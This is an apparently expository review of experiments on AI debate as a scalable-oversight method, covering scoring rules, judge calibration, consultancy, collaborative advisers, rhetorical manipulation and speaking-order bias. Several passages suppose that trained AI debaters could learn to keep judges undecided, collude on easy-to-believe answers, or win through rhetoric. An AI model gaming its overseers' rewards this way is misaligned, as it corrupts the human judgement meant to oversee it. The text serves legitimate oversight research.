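The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment couldn't read the science fiction stories being debated. They stated a probability for each of the two possible answers before the opening statements and again after every round, and the debaters could see these numbers. Each judge's score was the logarithm of the final probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round.

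A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if judges expect the highest score only when they report exactly what they believe. Suppose a judge believes that answer A is correct with probability q, but reports p. Before any penalties,

expected score = q × log₂ p + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − p)

As the reported probability p rises, the judge's expected score changes at a rate proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), where q is the probability the judge actually believes. The rate is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and negative when p is above q, so the judge expects the highest score from reporting q honestly. The table shows the expected scores for a judge who is 70% sure.

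| Reported probability | Score if A is correct | Score if A is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −2.00 |

A simpler rule that gave the judge p points for assigning probability p to the correct answer would not work, because a judge who was 70% sure would expect 0.58 points from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming certainty.

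The penalty for continuing is the same whatever the judge reports, so it doesn't affect honesty. It limits the judge's attention by lowering the score for each extra round, whereas feature debate sets a fixed cap. A judge who is 90% sure expects a score of −0.47 from stopping. Suppose another round would leave this judge at 95% with probability 0.8 and at 70% with probability 0.2. The average has to be 90%, because a Bayesian judge can't expect to become more confident in a particular answer. The expected score before the penalty then rises to −0.41, a gain of about 0.06, which is slightly more than the penalty of 0.05. Above roughly 99.4%, the judge should always stop, because even complete certainty would add less than 0.05.

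Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour, regardless of score, and relied on a leaderboard to make the score matter. Of the debates that judges got wrong, 25% ended after a single round and 8% ended as soon as the judge changed sides, which left the debaters no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round also discouraged judges from continuing, and that their penalty did not account for this.

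### Judges who could not read the story

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancy sessions. In consultancy, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters and advisers were people, most of them experienced competitive debaters. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest possible accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

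Accuracy alone doesn't show whether judges updated well. A judge with a correct prior who follows Bayes' rule should be *calibrated*, meaning that answers the judge considers 80% likely are correct 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues grouped the final probabilities into ten-point bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 11 points after debates and 17 after consultancies. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

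A logarithmic score penalizes these errors heavily. Debate judges averaged −0.89 and consultancy judges −1.24, while a judge who reported 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Consultancy judges were right three times out of four but would have scored better without listening. If they had reported 74% confidence in their chosen answer every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before penalties. Penalties for four rounds explain at most 0.20 of the 0.41-point difference, so the rest must come from badly calibrated probabilities.

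Human advisers quoted more of the story per round (402 characters) than the two debaters did together (362). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate needs less evidence because the opponent has had a chance to refute it. If so, the judges were drawing conclusions from what the opponent didn't say, like a strategic judge and unlike Kovařík and Carey's literal judge. A judge with only one adviser can't draw such conclusions, and dishonest human advisers deceived their judges 40% of the time.

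The experiment mainly tests updating, since its design kept most priors near 50%. The stories were fictional, so judges had little reason to favor either side beforehand, and in 91% of debates their initial probability was between 45% and 55%. The facts were only partly verified. Software marked exact quotations, up to 250 characters per speech, but debaters could say anything about the quoted text.

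The debaters' rewards were opposed but did not add up to zero. Each debater scored the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. If the judge stays at 50%, both score −1. If the judge is equally likely to end at 90% or 10%, each expects −1.74. Two evenly matched debaters would therefore both gain by leaving the judge undecided. Kovařík and Carey's score rules out such a shared gain when the debaters have different answers. Competitive debaters probably don't try to leave the judge undecided, but an AI system trained on this score might learn to.

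When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters and advisers with GPT-4, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story with AI debaters. To make the debaters more persuasive, a program generated 16 versions of each speech and kept the one that another model predicted would best persuade the judge. Human judges then reached 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, while AI judges reached 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy.

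In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers arguing without an opponent were more persuasive. This matters for models of debate, which assume that both sides play perfectly, because experiments with unskilled debaters may understate how much an opponent helps the judge. All these debates lasted three rounds, so the judges did not decide when to stop.

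### People who start from a false belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who often started out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One topic is whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. In a related pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and gave up.

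Participants first gave their view on the general topic, and Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of right and wrong views roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each read one three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with speeches of at most 100 words, and chose again. Another group questioned a single adviser, who defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

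| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The experiment counted changes in both directions. Of the judges who started out wrong, 35% corrected themselves after a debate and 41% after talking to the adviser, so the adviser seems at least as good at correcting mistaken judges. But the adviser also talked 44% of the initially correct judges out of the right answer, compared with 11% in debates, so the main benefit of having an opponent was that judges who were already right mostly stayed right. The adviser was assigned to a random side, and judges who simply tended to believe it would switch about equally often in both directions, as these did.

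The improvement in the debate group is statistically significant but modest. The group started below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the other group. The nine-point gap in final accuracy between the groups could easily be due to chance in samples this small. Judges who started with the wrong general view still ended up less accurate, going from 20% to 44% correct, while those who started with the right view went from 62% to 70%.

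A gap that narrows without closing fits Kovařík and Carey's biased judge, who updates correctly from a wrong prior. But the data can't confirm that people updated correctly, because nobody knows how strong the evidence in each debate was and the confidence ratings aren't probabilities. Someone choosing between two statements can report a confidence of 30 in their choice, which can't sensibly mean that they give it a 30% probability.

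The study also gave judges no verified facts. In the debate on American policy, the debater defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The judges couldn't look anything up, so they had to decide whom to believe. Few of the judges who were initially correct were persuaded to switch to the false side. This is some evidence that an opposing debater can help judges even without certified quotations, at least when the debater on the false side has to deny well-documented events.

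Carro and colleagues also tested whether correcting a belief about one statement helps people answer a different question on the same topic. After reading a debate about one statement, 89 other people answered the different question correctly 58% of the time, which isn't reliably better than chance.

Pooling judges' answers gave higher accuracy. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had seen the same debate into groups of three. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised the final figure to 65%. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate in a chat room, and accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63% while average confidence rose by five points. The pooling result fits the idea that some of the errors a judge makes because of limited capacity are random and average out across independent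 votes, although the groups of three existed only in the analysis.

### AI models as judges of the same statements

The AI judges had probably seen most of the true statements in training, so Carro and colleagues ran the debates both with the models as they were and with a prompt that assigned them a right or wrong general belief. The table shows the share of correct choices before and after a debate.

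| Judge | No assigned belief | Right belief assigned | Wrong belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% → 48% | 77% → 62% | 11% → 18% |

When the judges had no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved and the small model Gemma got much worse. The changes for the other three judges are too small to rule out chance. A debate can do little to help a judge that already knows the answer, and a persuasive case for the false statement can only hurt it. Gemma's losses also came mostly from debates that presented the argument for the false statement first.

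GPT-5.2's results with assigned beliefs are hard to explain by simple Bayesian updating. After reading the same debates, the version with the right belief became more accurate and the version with the wrong belief became less accurate. If the arguments were independent pros and cons, each would add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the judge believed at the start, so both versions should have moved in the same direction. They could move in opposite directions if the assigned belief changed how the judge interpreted the arguments. For example, a judge convinced that no supersonic airliner ever flew might take a mention of Concorde as proof that the speaker is unreliable.

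Another, more mundane explanation is that some of the models may just have stayed in character. The prompt asked them to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The human results are therefore a better test of the effect of a wrong prior.

Claude Sonnet 4 reacted to a single adviser in the opposite way. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it was assigned the right belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it was assigned the wrong one. Like the human judges, it seems to have deferred somewhat to whoever was speaking.

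### When the judge can see everything

In the experiments with stories, debate may help only because two opponents reveal more of the hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes this advantage. The judge sees a programming problem or a puzzle about patterns in grids, and a stronger model's solution, and has to say whether the solution is correct. A critic then states whether it agrees and why.

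Kovařík and Carey's judge would not need a critic here. Whether a program works follows from the program and the problem, so a judge who made no reasoning mistakes would already assign a probability of 0 or 1. Real judges haven't worked out everything that follows from what they can see. When the critic names an input on which the program fails, it points out a consequence that the judge missed and can check.

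The study compares debate with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the solution defends it alone. It scores judges by *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves every solution scores badly even if most are correct.

Debate raised this score by 0.14 to 0.16 for three of five combinations of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three successful cases, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful error if the verdicts serve as rewards, because it trains the model to produce similar ones. For one of the three combinations, a simpler prompt raised the score for consultancy, and the gain from debate halved to 0.07.

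Judges benefited from a critic when two conditions held. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was one of the judges that didn't benefit. Without a critic, it worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82% of the reviewed cases where its verdict was correct. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had said. The study covered only five combinations, and both conditions failed in the same two, so its results don't show which matters more.

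A stronger judge also gains less from having a critic. When the researchers replaced one judge with a model as large as the debaters, the judge's score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score with debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 0.14 to 0.03.

Further rounds rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. One well-chosen objection was usually enough here, provided the judge could verify it, whereas feature debates can need many rounds because every round reveals a new fact.

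The study therefore tests the assumption that judges update correctly, and it finds judges who fail by treating an argument as testimony. It provides little evidence about opposed rewards, since the critic may agree with the solution and both sides can win or both can lose. Kovařík and Carey warn against this arrangement because it can reward debaters for not challenging each other. But no model was trained on these rewards, so none could have learned to exploit them.

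### Advisers who are allowed to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to replace the opposed roles assumed in debate. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AI models had independently given different answers, one of them correct. In the debate version, each model had to defend its answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the two looked for the *crux*, the premise or step behind their disagreement. After each turn, either could adopt the other's answer, and they stopped once they agreed. A much weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

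| What the judge had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| no advice | 19.6% |
| a debate | 49.2% |
| two advisers who never saw each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| a collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Judges did worse when the advisers exchanged attacks in a debate than when they gave two separate monologues. Collaboration did better on average, but not for every judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they did without help. The weakest judge did 6.3 percentage points better with collaboration than with debate, while the two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. The other pair of advisers did not allow this comparison, because the judges available for it hardly differed in ability.

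A short calculation explains why the judge's strength matters. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the right side when the advisers disagree, and a the probability that the advisers are right when they have agreed. In a debate they always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is q. In the collaborative version, if the judge accepts any agreed answer, it is

P(agree) × a + P(disagree) × q

This is higher than q exactly when a is, assuming q is the same in both versions. Jiang and colleagues' advisers reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Collaborative accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on a, which the judge can't influence. A stronger judge has a higher q and can benefit more from a debate.

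Collaboration still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons when Jiang and colleagues selected questions so that each adviser was right about half the time. They did this to check whether collaboration had worked only because the weaker adviser gave way to the stronger one, who had been right 64.6% of the time.

But the judge in the collaborative version hardly revises its own beliefs. On every question, one adviser started with the correct answer, yet the judge reached the wrong verdict on more than a third of them, nearly always because that adviser had abandoned the answer. The judge then heard both advisers agree and had no objection to examine. In the debate version, one debater always defended the correct answer until the end.

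Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason in good faith. They changed the models' instructions, not their training, so the experiment shows that telling cooperative models to attack each other can confuse a weak judge. Kovařík and Carey's case for opposed rewards is about models that have learned to pursue a reward. If both advisers got a higher reward whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, they would have a reason to agree on whatever the judge found easiest to believe.

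## Speaking order and style in detective debates

Kovařík and Carey's judge responds only to the facts that debaters reveal, not to their wording or speaking order. Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested whether either influences people. They had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits, and changed how one side argued while keeping the story the same.

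### Heel marks and coat pockets

In one of the four stories, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party and later finds it gone. One debater correctly accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose coat has large pockets, but the hostess had hung the coat in a closet when he arrived.

The participants read only the debate, which has six speeches. Each side retells the story with the facts that suit it, then accuses its suspect, then rebuts the other side's accusation. In the manipulated debates, one side argued in one of four ways:

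- *Anchoring*: it kept returning to a fact from its opening and measured everything else against it.
- *Fallacies*: it used one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations exist.
- *Jargon*: it described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- *Length*: it spoke for longer and gave an additional reason.

Each story had one debate without manipulation and 16 with it (four manipulations, two sides, two versions), for a total of 68 debates. Each participant judged one debate and earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit.

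Before the experiment, six AI models judged every debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. The results therefore apply to rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and unfiltered rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training debaters to win would also favor rhetoric that works, so the selected debates are a reasonable test of what a judge might face.

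### A shift towards the manipulated side

| Manipulated side | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| first speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The first speaker's win rate was 17.2 percentage points higher when the first speaker's side was manipulated than when the second's was. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift towards the manipulated side.

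In their statistical model, a manipulation changes the log-odds by the same amount whichever side uses it. The figure for debates without manipulation should then fall between those for the other two groups, at about 61%, but it was higher than both. With only 72 judges, this could be chance. Still, the table gives good evidence that manipulation helped the second speaker and no evidence that it helped the first, who may have had less to gain.

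| Manipulation | Shift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind of manipulation, so no single kind had a statistically significant effect, and the data can't show which works best. The estimate for length is also hard to attribute to style, because the longer speeches contained a second reason with its own facts. The judges hadn't read the story, so even an ideal Bayesian judge might have changed their belief in response to those facts.

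Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal and left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon. The 2018 proposal relies on opponents to make such replies. The experiment shows that rhetoric works on people when the opponent ignores it, but it didn't test whether rhetoric still works after the opponent replies.

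Some evidence suggests that a reply would help. After giving their verdicts, 30% of the judges of manipulated debates correctly identified the manipulated side. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the other judges had chosen it 63% of the time. However, judges may have been quicker to call a side biased because they had just rejected it. Judges were also poor at telling whether a debate had been manipulated. Biased reasoning was reported by 55% of judges in manipulated debates and 49% in unmanipulated ones.

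The judges' explanations suggest that their accuracy depended on which evidence they focused on. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of the judges who were wrong had focused on the colonel's pockets. Across all four stories, though, judges who relied on physical evidence still chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, so relying on it didn't protect them from the manipulations.

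Manipulation left overall accuracy unchanged at just over 51%, because the study's design made it help the true side as often as the false side. In training, both debaters would be rewarded for whatever rhetoric works, and rhetorical skill would matter more relative to being right.

### An advantage for the first speaker

Speaking order made a bigger difference than style. The table shows how often judges were right.

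| | True side spoke first | True side spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| All debates | 63% | 41% |
| Debates without manipulation | 75% | 32% |

This is the reverse of the second-mover advantage in feature debate and the MNIST experiment, where the second debater benefits from seeing the opponent's move before replying. Liu and colleagues largely removed that benefit by planning the content of every speech in advance. The accusations did not respond to the other side, and each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opposing case. The experiment therefore tests how people react to the order in which they read two prepared cases. A debater free to adapt might still prefer to go second.

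Anchoring could explain why the judges favoured the first speaker, whether or not a debater deliberately exploited it. The judges learned the story from the first speaker and may have fitted the second speaker's version into it. Suppose the first speaker's case adds 2.0 to the log-odds of one suspect's guilt and the second speaker's case subtracts 2.0. A Bayesian judge who starts at even odds also ends at even odds. A judge who starts at even odds but gives the second case only half its proper weight ends at log-odds of 1.0, or a 0.73 probability of guilt. If the speakers swap places, the same judge ends at 0.27.

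The main weakness of the order result is that each story had a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the order effect can't be separated from differences between the stories. In the table below, the readers are people who had read the full text on the website that published the stories. Their column gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes that went to the two suspects. The AI column covers the debate without manipulation, and the last column covers the 242 participants who explained their verdicts.

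| Story | True side spoke | Readers blaming the culprit | AI judges right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing quarterback | first | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| diamond necklace | first | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| missing briefcase | second | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| leprechaun's trophy | second | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

If speaking order had no effect and the stories differed only in difficulty, the two stories in which the true side spoke first would still take the top two places one time in six. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but their test treats the judges as independent and doesn't account for there being only four stories.

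The other columns are still some evidence of an order effect. Readers of the full stories found the culprits in the last two stories about as easy to identify as those in the first two, and the AI judges did better on the last two. Difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but 22 points is a very uncertain estimate of the order effect. The first speaker was also always called Side A, so some people may have preferred that label or the first option.

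### AI judges and the last word

The six AI models chose the second speaker in 15 of their 24 verdicts on the debates without manipulation. Twenty-four verdicts are too few to establish a preference, but other experiments have tested AI judges on a larger scale.

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, asked GPT-3.5 to pick the winners of 1,300 written debates from the website debate.org. They selected the debates so that the side with the last word had won the audience vote in half of them. When the prompt called the two sides A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the side with the last word 64% of the time. It also picked the side labeled B more often than the side labeled A, and the side the question mentioned second more often than the first, so the wording of the prompt can cause part of what looks like an effect of speaking order.

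The website's audience seems to have favoured the last speaker too, who won the vote in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. Unlike those in the detective debates, these speakers could answer everything their opponents had written. But the speaking order wasn't random, and the last speaker usually argued against the proposition, so the two sides may have differed in other ways.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges were about equally accurate in *sequential* and *simultaneous* debates. In sequential debates, Bob sees Alice's latest argument before writing his own. In simultaneous debates, both write at once and see only the previous rounds. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judges were four models of equal or lower ability, and the questions came from nine tasks with 128 questions each.

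Equal accuracy doesn't rule out a preference for the second speaker. Each debater defended the true answer about half the time, so if the preference raised accuracy by ten points when Bob was right and lowered it by ten when Alice was right, the average would stay the same. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often preferred one answer position, and that the preference was stronger in debate than in the other methods they tested. Khan and colleagues found a similar preference in people and in their AI judges, particularly GPT-3.5.

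Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, counted wins by speaking position. Four AI models debated 145 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, and each model opened half of them. A judge with no preference for either position would give the second speaker about half the wins, or 145, and luck alone would rarely take the count above 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than luck could explain.

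But the second speaker may often have had the easier side. The opener chose which position to defend after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the opener's own views. Openers often switched to the position the described judge would like. The real judge had no such personality and was told to be objective, and it tended to favour the same position on a given question whoever defended it. If both models chose the position the real judge disfavoured when they opened, the second speaker would win both debates even if the judge had no bias towards the last speaker.

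Speaking early can also matter when there is no separate judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), AI models debate in turn and settle on the majority's answer. A strong model had less influence, and the group's answers were less accurate, when it spoke after two weaker models than when it spoke before them.

These experiments don't support a general rule about which speaking position is better, so a designer would have to measure the effect for the particular judge and format.

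### Random order and simultaneous turns

Drawing the speaking order at random makes it fair, even if we don't know which position has the advantage. Neither debater can expect to benefit from the order, and training that averages over many debates won't favour one side because of it.

Individual verdicts remain unreliable even if the speaking order is drawn at random. If the whole gap in the detective debates came from speaking order, the true side would win 52% of the time under a random draw, the average of 63% and 41%. At least 22 of every 100 verdicts would depend on the draw, and someone who relies on a single debate can't tell whether its verdict is one of them.

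An order effect can also lower average accuracy when the order is random. Suppose a judge would be right 90% of the time without the effect, and speaking first adds 1.0 to a side's log-odds of winning while speaking second subtracts 1.0. The judge is then right 96% of the time when the true side goes first and 77% when it goes second. The average drops to 86% because accuracy can rise at most 10 points above 90% but can fall much further below it.

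As in feature debate, swapping the order can reveal some of these errors. Kenton and colleagues judged both orders, with a new debate for each, and found no significant gain in average accuracy, so they concluded that randomising the position was enough. Randomising is reasonable for measuring accuracy over many questions, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a single verdict. With human judges, each order also needs a different person, since anyone who has already read the debate has an opinion.

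Simultaneous turns give both speakers the same number of chances to reply. In a sequential debate with three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the opponent's speeches, but the first speaker can answer only two. If both write at once, each can answer two. The judge still reads one side first, however, so anchoring can remain. The detective debates were already close to this format because the speeches hardly depended on each other, yet the first speaker still did much better.

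Simultaneous turns work best with a random or swapped reading order. In their later experiment on people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues produced each debate in both orders to avoid favouring the second speaker.

Simultaneous turns don't suit debates that depend on one debater responding to the other. In Glazer and Rubinstein's television example, the judge makes fewer mistakes if Bob hears Alice's quotation before he chooses his own. A debater who has to pick out the false claim in an opponent's argument also needs to see the argument first. In such debates the designer has to keep the turns sequential and can randomise only who starts.
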